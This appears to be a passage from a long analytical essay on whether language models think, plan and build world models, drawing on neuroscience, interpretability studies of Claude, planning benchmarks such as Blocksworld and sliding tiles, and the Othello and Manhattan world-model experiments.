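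In this design, the language model translates and the simulation does the reasoning about blocks. Tenenbaum thinks the AI industry has the relationship "backward" because it treats language as the source of thinking and everything else as a tool. His experiments show that this division of labor can work, but they don't rule out that a language model could learn to do both jobs, and the results on stacked blocks come from older models.

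### What the one-type view has to include

A language model that did only what the human language network does would look up the meanings of words, combine them, and turn messages into sentences. It could not reason about the world, so it would not be thinking as Fedorenko and colleagues define it. By that definition, the one-type view is true only if language models do more than process language.

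Somers does ask for more, since he defines understanding as grasping what is going on. In his sprinkler example, ChatGPT had to recognize the parts in a photograph and use knowledge about valves, and both take functional competence. Newport's reported comparison of a language model with the brain's language center implies that the model can do much less. An isolated language network might work out that Max wanted to turn something on, but not which valve he should turn. If Newport accepts that the models have the understanding Somers describes, he has to give up the comparison or treat it as very loose.

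Someone could still argue that language processing is its own type of thinking. The multiple demand network is active when people solve logic problems and shows little activity during social reasoning, but solving a logic problem still counts as thinking. Likewise, the language network could show little activity during logic and social reasoning because it does a different kind of thinking. Language processing might be an example of Hofstadter's "seeing as", since a listener has to hear "bank" as a lender and not as the side of a river.

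The brain evidence can't rule out that processing language is a kind of thinking, because it shows that language is separate from other abilities but not which abilities count as thinking. If processing language does count, though, a system could be said to think just because it picks the right sense of "bank", even if it has no idea why anyone would borrow money. Most people who ask whether ChatGPT thinks have more than that in mind.

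### Language as a medium for thought

Rothschild uses language models as evidence about what language can do for thought. He argues that only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects, such as physics, numbers and other people's aims. Systems trained on board games or video may excel at one task but lack this breadth.

Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out most irrelevant detail. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million at low quality. Nearly all the extra information is irrelevant to someone who needs to get home. A system that predicts video has to deal with details like the light on the wheels and the thief's jacket, while one that predicts text can start from the categories people care about. He concludes that language makes general reasoning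 computationally manageable.

He says a system with no training on language would prove him wrong if it could continue videos in ways that required good reasoning about causes, numbers and people's aims. So would a system that could learn unfamiliar games as quickly as people do. In a note from May 2026, he writes that newer video-trained systems such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 deserve discussion but probably wouldn't change the basic argument.

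The models may succeed as much because of what the text says as because of the format of language. Billions of sentences about bicycles, theft and getting home contain knowledge about the world, and Rothschild admits that a model can't learn the language separately from that knowledge. He also says his view is compatible with the evidence from aphasia, since language could make some inferences easier without being necessary for them. Because people have senses and much more built-in structure, the models show only that language *could* transform a mind, not that it transformed ours.

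If Rothschild is right, training on language can give a system abilities that the brain's language network lacks. This would support the one-type view, because the understanding that view attributes to models could come from text, even though language and reasoning are separate in the human brain.

Buckner thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a model trained only on text is a general intelligence. He suggests instead using it as one part of a larger system, where it would do some of the work of inner speech. A child learning to tie her shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which reminds her of the next step, keeps her attention on the task, and helps to coordinate her memory, eyes and hands.

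Google researchers built a robot system along these lines. One component described the scene in words, another reported whether an action had succeeded, and a language model used both to choose what to do. When a block was too heavy to lift and the model received a hint about why, it proposed finding a lighter one. Here the language model does more than the human language network, because it has to use the fact that a block is heavy to choose another action. Buckner's comparison with inner speech therefore doesn't imply that the model only processes language.

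Inner speech seems to be one of several ways of thinking. Some people report having almost none. In one study, they did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but were not clearly worse at switching between tasks.

Words may help models for reasons that have little to do with what the words mean. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic questions raised an older OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. Pfau and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to write meaningless dots before answering, and the models scored 94% to 100% on two artificial tasks that they could not solve without the dots. The dots gave the network more steps to compute the answer, so a model's reasoning does not have to happen in its written "inner speech".

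### Looking for the same division inside a model

Researchers can test the reasoning of a person with aphasia without using words, for example by asking them to arrange pictures. A text-only model has to read every question, so any test of its reasoning is also partly a test of its language. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, makes this criticism of attempts to separate formal from functional competence in models. In a standard test for children, a child learns that a candy box contains a pencil, then has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside would expect to find. The child has to set aside what she knows to answer "candy", but a model might give the same answer because of some pattern in the wording.

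Van Dijk recommends rewording the questions, asking each one several times and measuring how confident the model is in its answers. He also warns against treating thought as something a system either has or lacks, since people are good at some kinds of reasoning and bad at others. These precautions are sensible, but better questions alone won't reveal whether a model uses different processes for language and reasoning.

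The localizer offers a more direct test. Researchers can give a model sentences and strings of made-up words, and find the artificial neurons that respond more to the sentences. They can then switch these neurons off and test the model on arithmetic or logic written in symbols, with a one-symbol answer so that it doesn't have to compose a sentence. If the model loses its grammar but can still solve the problems, it resembles the patients with aphasia. If the same model also showed the opposite pattern, as in the Claude experiment, where reasoning failed and fluency survived, the two results would be good evidence that it handles language and reasoning separately. If grammar and problem-solving failed together, language and reasoning would share much of their machinery in the model, and we could learn little about how it works from the division in the human brain.

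Neither result would show whether the model understands what it reads. To find out, researchers could describe one situation in English, in Japanese and in a picture, and look for an internal state that all three produce. Suppose this state represents a woman as needing money, and the researchers change it so that she needs a place to sleep. If the model then gives suitable new answers to many different questions about her, in either language and still in grammatical sentences, it is using a grasp of the situation that doesn't depend on particular words. The one-type view needs evidence of this kind. If the answers change only for the wording used to find the state, the model has something closer to formal competence.

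## Whether language models plan

Newport denies that language models plan. Researchers at Anthropic have tested whether a model plans when it writes rhyming poems. They altered the model's representation of a later word and checked whether the words before it changed. But a rhyme is only a few words away, so we also need evidence from puzzles, where a model can work things out in a chain of thought, and from agents that carry out long tasks.

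### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, writes couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic guessed that the model more or less improvised, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

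Single neurons in the network respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features led to the word "rabbit". Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for similar sounds, and these had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

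Because the stand-in only approximates Claude, the researchers tested the idea on Claude itself. The "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like", which makes sense because "like a" leads naturally to an animal. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude chose wording that led to "habit" instead. Changing the features affected the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break.

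They also artificially activated Claude's features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and 70% of the lines ended in the chosen word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes with "light", so the intervention overrode Claude's aim of rhyming. But Claude still wrote a sensible line that led to the new ending, which it could not have done by choosing each word without regard to the line's final word.

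Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Claude may not have planned, or the method may have missed the plan. They say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can plan a line of verse, but not how often it does.

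### Concepts a model uses without writing them

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found another example with a simpler method, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer of the network, they calculated how a small change to the vector at one token affects the final vectors at that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

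$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

Here *h* is a vector inside the network, *ℓ* is the layer, and *t* and *t′* are positions in the text. Multiplying a vector by this average and then applying the network's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words that the vector tends to make the model output, now or later. The researchers can also swap two words by exchanging how strongly the vector points toward each, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged.

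After the line "The soldier marched into the night", "fight" ranked highly before Claude wrote the next line, "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. This result is clearer than the one in the rabbit in the moonlight example because the line still rhymes and an earlier word, "coming", changed to suit the new ending.

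The experiment in which swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer about an animal's legs from 8 to 6 comes from the same paper. Across 50 questions that depended on an unstated intermediate fact, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as it should if Claude first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

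Claude uses "spider" as a fact to reach an answer, not as a later step to prepare for, so it is not a plan. But planning also requires a model to hold something in mind and use it without writing it down. Claude Opus 4.5 can do this for more than one step. While it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of the lists make no sense to the researchers. The lists also don't show how Claude relates the active concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", to one another. This is a particular problem for studying plans, because the same steps in a different order may be useless.

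### How far ahead models look

Anthropic studied its own models, and the results for other models are less clear. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a representation as planning only if it helps cause both the planned word and the earlier text that prepares for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a", and features for "accountant" can cause it to do so. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

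Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for planned rhymes in three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the network's state at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then replaced internal states to test which models depended on this information, and only Gemma-3-27B did. In the other models, the information may be a side effect of reading the first line, which already determines what would rhyme.

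*What's the Plan?* reports that researchers could steer many models' rhymes and answers to questions by altering the models' internal states. This is compatible with Ma and Rui's result, because a model may be able to use a planned word that researchers supply without normally supplying one itself.

So language models sometimes choose a word with a later one in view. It is still reasonable to think that they rarely look beyond the next line without writing anything down. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that writing things down makes a difference. When they suppressed the most active concepts inside Claude, it did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer directly than if it could write out the steps. The written steps apparently served some of the same functions as the suppressed concepts.

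### The claim that models cannot plan

Computer scientists tested written plans for years before anyone looked for plans inside a model. In this field, a planning problem has a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions with rules about when each is allowed. A plan is a list of actions. It is valid if each action is allowed in the state produced by the earlier ones and the final state meets the goal. A separate program can therefore check whether a plan is valid, regardless of how sensible it sounds.

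A standard planning problem is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks, one block at a time. Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, and his colleagues used it to argue that language models do not really plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument as being that the models retrieve something like plans they have seen instead of simulating how each action changes the world. Kambhampati concluded in 2024 that language models could help with planning, for instance by suggesting where another program should search, but could not produce correct plans by themselves.

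This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. Models did badly on PlanBench, the usual set of test problems, even though its problems had at most five blocks and needed no more than 16 steps. Models failed almost completely when researchers replaced words such as "stack" with random strings. Renaming does not change the problem, so it should not have affected a system that worked from the rules.

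Reasoning models do better, but they too have failed on larger problems. In "The Illusion of Thinking" (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones.

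In a reply called "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", Alex Lawsen objected that the test caused some of these failures. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. A model that has to write out every move may reach its output limit even if it knows the method, and Lawsen found that models could write a short program to produce the moves. The study also counted it as a failure when models didn't solve river-crossing puzzles that have no solution.

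These objections explain some of the failures on the largest puzzles, but not all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, yet failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. The Tower of Hanoi may have been easier because a simple rule gives the next move, while in a river crossing a person usually has to try possibilities and abandon some of them. The river crossing may also have been rarer in the training text. In either case, the number of steps in a solution is a poor measure of how much planning it takes.

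### Sliding tiles

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, used a puzzle whose longest shortest solution is only 31 moves, so a model has plenty of room to write the answer. Eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one empty space, and the player slides neighboring tiles into the space until they are in order. Here is a very easy one, with a dot for the space:

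| Start | Slide 8 down | Slide 5 left | Slide 6 up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 4 8 5 | 4 · 5 | 4 5 · | 4 5 6 |
| 7 · 6 | 7 8 6 | 7 8 6 | 7 8 · |

At the start, the player can move 7, 8 or 6. After the first move, the space is in the middle, and the player can move 2, 4, 5 or 8. Someone who forgot that the space had moved might try to slide 7, which is now impossible. The player therefore has to keep an exact picture of the board and choose well among the legal moves. In this example, every right move puts a tile where it belongs, but in harder puzzles the player often has to move a tile out of its proper place to let another past.

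Schepanowski and Ling gave 50 random puzzles to four models, which could not run code or use other tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt showed it how to search systematically. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with one of the three versions of the prompt and none with the other two. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, solved none. Gemini and Llama made illegal moves more often than any other error.

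For example, in one attempt Gemini decided to solve the puzzle row by row from the top, which is a sensible plan. After several correct moves, it slid tile 6 down, but in its written copy of the board it moved tile 2 down as well. It then tried to slide tile 1 into a corner that tile 2 still occupied. This was a reasonable next step in its plan, but only on the board it had written down. Whether models can keep track of a changing situation is a separate question from whether they can plan, but losing track can look like a failure to plan.

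When an attempt failed, the researchers let the model try up to three more times from the last valid position. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68% when they told it what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution would take. In the puzzles it solved, it still made an average of 49 moves where 21 would have been enough, and used about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens.

To separate planning from tracking, the researchers then tracked the board themselves. On each turn they showed the model the current position, the legal moves and the previous move, and asked for one move. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. GPT-5-mini usually kept making legal moves until it reached the limit of 50, but made little progress.

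Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to track the board. That is probably right for a model choosing one move at a time, but each turn in the test was a fresh request, so the model could not see the earlier positions or any plan it had made for the next ten moves. A person who lost her memory after every move would also go round in circles. A fairer test would keep track of the board for the model and let it read its notes from previous turns. If the model still went round in circles, the cause would be poor planning.

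### Results from newer models

The sliding-tile study tested models from 2025, and newer ones have improved a great deal on other planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, based on those in an international planning competition. They gave the models no tools and used a separate program to check every plan. In the 2026 revision of the paper, the results were:

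| System | Problems solved | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, and the models produced several valid plans more than 200 steps long. Kambhampati's claim that a language model can't produce correct plans by itself is therefore out of date.

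The results with scrambled names are the most important, because scrambling tests whether a model works from the rules or from familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were scrambled. Its chain of thought often identified four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, so memory may have helped with those. It never identified the other four kinds, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems in total.

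The conventional programs still use far less computing power. They typically need a few seconds on one ordinary processor, while a large language model needs a great deal of specialized hardware. This is a good reason not to use a language model for a delivery schedule, but it has no bearing on whether the model plans.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much better at some kinds of problem than others. It solved all 45 problems of one kind, in which the same few actions repeat, while the program that did best overall solved 30. In Sokoban, where a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares, it solved only 15 of 45, and the program solved 22. The worker can't pull boxes, so a player has to foresee which pushes would leave a box stuck in the wrong corner.

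The models may be planning, or they may have learned good recipes. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers. This method always works and doesn't require comparing possible futures.

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked more closely at how Gemini 3 Pro handles these problems. In their main tests, the model had to dig certain blocks out of their towers and stack them. If *T* is the set of blocks it needs, and *d* is the number of blocks on top of each, the shortest plan has this many steps:

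$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,d(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

Suppose the goal is to put block 3 on block 16, but seven blocks are stacked on block 3 and three on block 16. Moving each of those ten blocks to the table takes two steps (lifting it and putting it down), and moving block 3 takes two more, so the plan has 22 steps. To find this plan, the model had to work out how the blocks were stacked from a shuffled list of facts such as "block 34 is on block 3".

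When Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest possible plan, however many steps that plan had. At that rate, it would need roughly 1,000 tokens for the plan above. Bohnet and colleagues take this constant rate as evidence that the model works through the problem step by step. The summaries of its reasoning fit this interpretation, since they list the blocks above each block it needs. But the researchers could see only summaries, and they say they can't rule out that the model was repeating a pattern.

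They also write that the model's successful plans were almost always the shortest possible. But in another comparison in the same paper, when the number of blocks to stack increased, the model solved about 58% of the problems, but only 21% in the fewest steps. When each tower contained two needed blocks, it solved about as many, but only 10% in the fewest steps, and its plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. Clearing one tower after another is no longer the best method in these problems, and the model seems to have had no equally good replacement.

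Even so, a recipe can be part of planning. A cook who always prepares the vegetables before heating the pan chooses one step because of a later one, even though she worked out the order years ago. Gemini has to use the goal to decide which towers to take apart, so it plans in the sense that it represents a goal and uses it to choose steps. There is much weaker evidence that it compares several possible futures and rejects the bad ones. Problems that depend on this, such as Sokoban, are among those where it does worst.

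### What long tasks show about agents

An agent can get around some of these limits by using tools. It could solve a sliding-tile puzzle by writing and running a short search program, which is why Schepanowski and Ling ruled out tools. The program would do the looking ahead, while the model would decide to use it. Whether the agent has planned the solution depends on whether we count the program as part of the agent. The same question comes up when we ask whether an agent's notes are part of its memory.

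The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the estimated length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon would probably fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself spends on them.

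In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The measurements are therefore least reliable for the long tasks that seem to need the most planning.

A long task can also consist of many short ones. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails 30 tests. It can run the tests, read the first error message, fix that error and start again. The whole repair might take a person two days, but the agent never has to think about the tenth error while it is fixing the first. It will get stuck, though, if an early repair makes a later one impossible.

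Feedback of this kind helps. GPT-5-Thinking more than doubled its success with sliding tiles when it could correct its mistakes. But an agent that uses feedback well can still be planning, since people also change their plans when something goes wrong. The time horizon counts only whether the agent finishes, so it doesn't measure how much of the agent's success comes from looking ahead and how much comes from good next steps.

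To test whether agents plan, researchers could give them tasks in which an early choice matters only at the end. For example, an agent might build a walking guide and have to choose between two map services at the start. Both work equally well during development, but only one works without an internet connection, and the instructions say that the finished guide must work in the mountains. The agent gets no warning if it chooses badly and can't change services later. In a second version, the guide must instead show live bus times, which only the other service provides.

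An agent that only picks a good next step would have no reason to choose differently in the two versions. If its choice fits the final requirement in both, it is planning at least that far ahead, and researchers could add more work between the choice and the end of the task to find how far ahead it can plan. They would need unfamiliar requirements, since an agent may have already learned that hikers need offline maps. They could also change the agent's written plan before it makes the choice. If it makes the same choice however the plan is changed, the plan is not guiding what it does.

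## Whether language models have a model of the world

Newport says that language models have no world model that they can update, and once said that they have none at all. Whether he is right depends on what "world model" means. Researchers use the term for at least three things, all of which a taxi driver has. She knows the streets of her city, which change little from day to day. She knows where she is, and updates this at every corner. She also knows enough about what affects traffic to say what would happen if the city closed a bridge.

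In a language model, the street map would correspond to structure stored in the weights. Knowing where she is would correspond to a continually updated representation of the current situation, held in the vectors the network computes or in text it has written. Knowing about the bridge would correspond to a causal model, which represents what makes things happen and so gives right answers about cases that haven't occurred. A language model could have any of these without the others.

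### The Othello experiment

The claim that next-token prediction can produce a world model goes back largely to an experiment with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color, so a single move can change many squares.

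Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order the players filled them. The researchers didn't tell the network the rules, or even that the squares formed a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training set, so the network hadn't simply memorized games.

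They then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe of an untrained network. To find out whether the network used this information, they picked a square, adjusted the internal vectors until the probe's reading of that square changed, and let the network continue. Across 1,000 tests, the network made an average of 0.12 errors in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 when they left the vectors alone. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar positions.

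The experiment is relevant to two of the three meanings. The network stores the rules for changing discs in its weights, and it computes a representation of the current board from the moves so far.

The successful probes were small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the possibility that they computed the board state themselves when the transformer hadn't. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the transformer's activity, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely resolved this doubt. The transformer represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white, so a probe for "black" has to detect opposite signals on alternate turns. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" work well, and researchers can use them to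 edit the transformer's representation of the board.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared these probes with a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed color. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 99% accurate, which closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), other researchers have found linear representations of the board even in single-layer transformers.

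*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) raises doubt about how much a network's representation of the board affects its moves. It looked for sequences of moves that would lead game-playing networks to predict illegal moves, and found that choosing sequences to confuse the board probe was not an effective method. The changes to a network's state that most affected the probe's reading had almost no effect on the next move. This is hard to reconcile with the edits in the Othello experiment, unless the connection between board and moves varies between networks.

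The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models, and connected this with understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but argues that calling this representation a world model doesn't justify any broader claim about understanding.

### A street map of Manhattan

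In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued that checking whether a network's next move is legal is too easy a test. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the game. Nearly all positions allow the same next moves, so telling two of them apart may take a long series of moves.

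Their main test used taxi rides on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the distances, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time, and the first found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

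The researchers then compared pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. A network that knows where it is should allow the same onward directions after both. They also forced the networks off their routes with random detours:

| Training routes | Same onward directions allowed | Valid rides without detours | 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
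| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, distances altered | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the directions given by the network trained on random walks. The map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

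The two networks trained on short routes had little need for a full map. A driver who has memorized good routes does well until a closed road forces her off them. Random walks cover more of the city, including turns that good routes leave out. The researchers found the same pattern in the two networks from the Othello experiment. The one trained on random games handled forced moves, while the one trained on tournament games failed immediately. This may matter for language models, because people mostly write about what usually happens.

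Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside the random-walk network and found a much better map than its directions suggested. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity, and could change that activity to represent a different intersection. When they set the internal position to an intersection next to the destination, the network's next move was the one that would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. To check the streets, they set the internal position to an intersection, gave the network a move and looked at which intersections became more active. The correct intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

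They traced the bad directions instead to overlap among the network's representations of intersections, because it fits more than 4,500 of them into a small part of its internal space. On a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the representation of a wrong intersection can become more active. The network may then produce a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the taxi's true position. Strengthening the true signal made illegal turns much less likely. Positions this deep into a ride and this far from the destination were about 50 times as common in the test as in training.

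The comparison of routes was also less informative than it looked. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the network had placed both routes at the correct intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came from the difficulty of the rest of the ride, so a network can have a good map and still fail the test. But this network had already done best in the earlier study, and its good map doesn't show that the networks trained on short routes had one.

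These results are enough to show that a network trained on next-token prediction can store an accurate model of something. They are much weaker evidence about chatbots, which learn from text on every subject. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, from February 2025, Mitchell judged that there was no strong evidence of abstract world models in large language models. Mitchell saw some evidence of them in networks trained on narrow subjects, but also evidence that such networks rely on "bags of heuristics", meaning large collections of separate rules of thumb. Quanta Magazine compares these collections to the reports of blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant.

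Skeptics should change their minds if researchers find, for example, that a large language model uses one internal representation of the London Underground to plan routes, handle closures and answer unfamiliar questions about the network. Editing a single connection between stations in that representation should then change the model's answers to all three kinds of question. If the model instead used a separate shortcut for each kind, that would favor the skeptics.

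### Losing track of a game or a story

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, is mostly concerned with the running picture. In his mid-2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of things in some part of the world. An ant has one because it tracks its position as it wanders and can then walk straight home. A conventional chess program has one in its record of which piece is on which square.

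Marcus argues that language models have no model of the world. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly said no and explained the rule. But in a game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT made an illegal jump with its queen. He thinks a model can imitate recorded games in the opening, when positions are familiar, but fails once they become new. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, also got OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to make illegal moves, in some cases after only four moves.

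Newer models have replaced the ones that played these games in 2025, so the games don't show how often a current chatbot makes illegal moves. Even if a chatbot now plays legally, the model itself might not be keeping track of the board. In *LLMs are not like you and me*, Marcus passes on a report from Acher that a large AI company had added program code to deal with illegal chess moves. A fair test would therefore need any such tools switched off.

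An illegal move is good evidence that a model has lost track of the position, but it may have been tracking it until then. People who play chess without seeing the board also sometimes make illegal moves. Marcus emphasizes that nobody can point to an explicit database inside a language model, but the Othello network has none either, and it hardly ever makes an illegal move. He called Othello the only solid result of its kind he knew of, and the Manhattan network is now another.

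The seating puzzles that Vafa and colleagues gave to language models are closer to ordinary reading. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have three seats. "Ana is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "Ben is in seat 2 and Cal is in seat 3", so any further statement consistent with one is consistent with the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one possible arrangement. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements after both only 21% of the time. The test is strict, because a single disagreement counts as a failure. The result also comes from a 2023 model.

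Newer models have done much better on problems that require tracking a changing situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has solved many planning problems in which one illegal step would have made the plan invalid. It is hard to see how a model could write so many valid plans without keeping track of the situation in some way, although it may do part of this tracking in its chain of thought.

Some evidence also comes from inside language models. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on two models that researchers had trained further on simple artificial texts. The models' internal activity contained at least weak information about the state of the world the texts described.

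So a language model can keep a picture of a situation and update it, at least while the relevant text is in its context window. Newport's claim is too strong if he means this never happens. Marcus has a better case when he says the picture is unreliable. Researchers could test this further with the story in which a character moves some keys from a drawer to a bowl. They could find the state that represents the keys' location, change it from the bowl to a shelf, and ask the model where the character should look and what she might knock over when she reaches for the keys. If all the answers changed to fit the shelf, Marcus could no longer say that the model keeps no picture of the scene. If the best current models still lost track of the keys in a long story, even when they could write notes as they read, that would support his criticism much better than the chess games from 2025 do.

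### Pieces that do not fit together

A model could represent many things correctly and still fail to detect that some of them conflict. The forum post *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”* compares a language model's knowledge to a bag of photographs, each showing a small part of a map. The model can join three or four to answer a question but never assembles the whole map, so it doesn't detect that some pieces can't fit together. The post's main evidence comes from mathematical proofs, in which a model may define a symbol one way, later assume something incompatible about it, and continue the proof.

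The author isn't sure this difference between models and people will last. Larger models keep larger pieces consistent, though the improvement seems to require making the models much larger. People may notice and repair inconsistencies without a bigger brain, but the author isn't confident of that either.

Several replies point out that people also hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. One person played a video game for dozens of hours while assuming that an extra unit of food was worth about as much as an extra unit of industry, and that equal percentage increases in the two were also worth about the same. These assumptions conflict, because a 10% increase typically added ten times as much industry as food. The player eventually noticed this. It is therefore useful to compare how often people and models find such conflicts without help, and whether they then correct everything that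 depended on the mistake.

Another reply suggests testing a model by shuffling together the sentences of two proofs that use the same letters for different things, then asking it to rebuild both. It also suggests planting a contradiction in a long document and giving the model some other task that depends on it. A model that regularly stopped to sort out the contradiction would be doing what the post says is missing.

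### Predicting orbits without gravity

A causal model has to do more than describe a situation correctly. In Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, Mitchell describes human concepts as mental models that let people infer causes and predict the results of actions, even in unfamiliar circumstances.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used the history of astronomy to separate this from prediction. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

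$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

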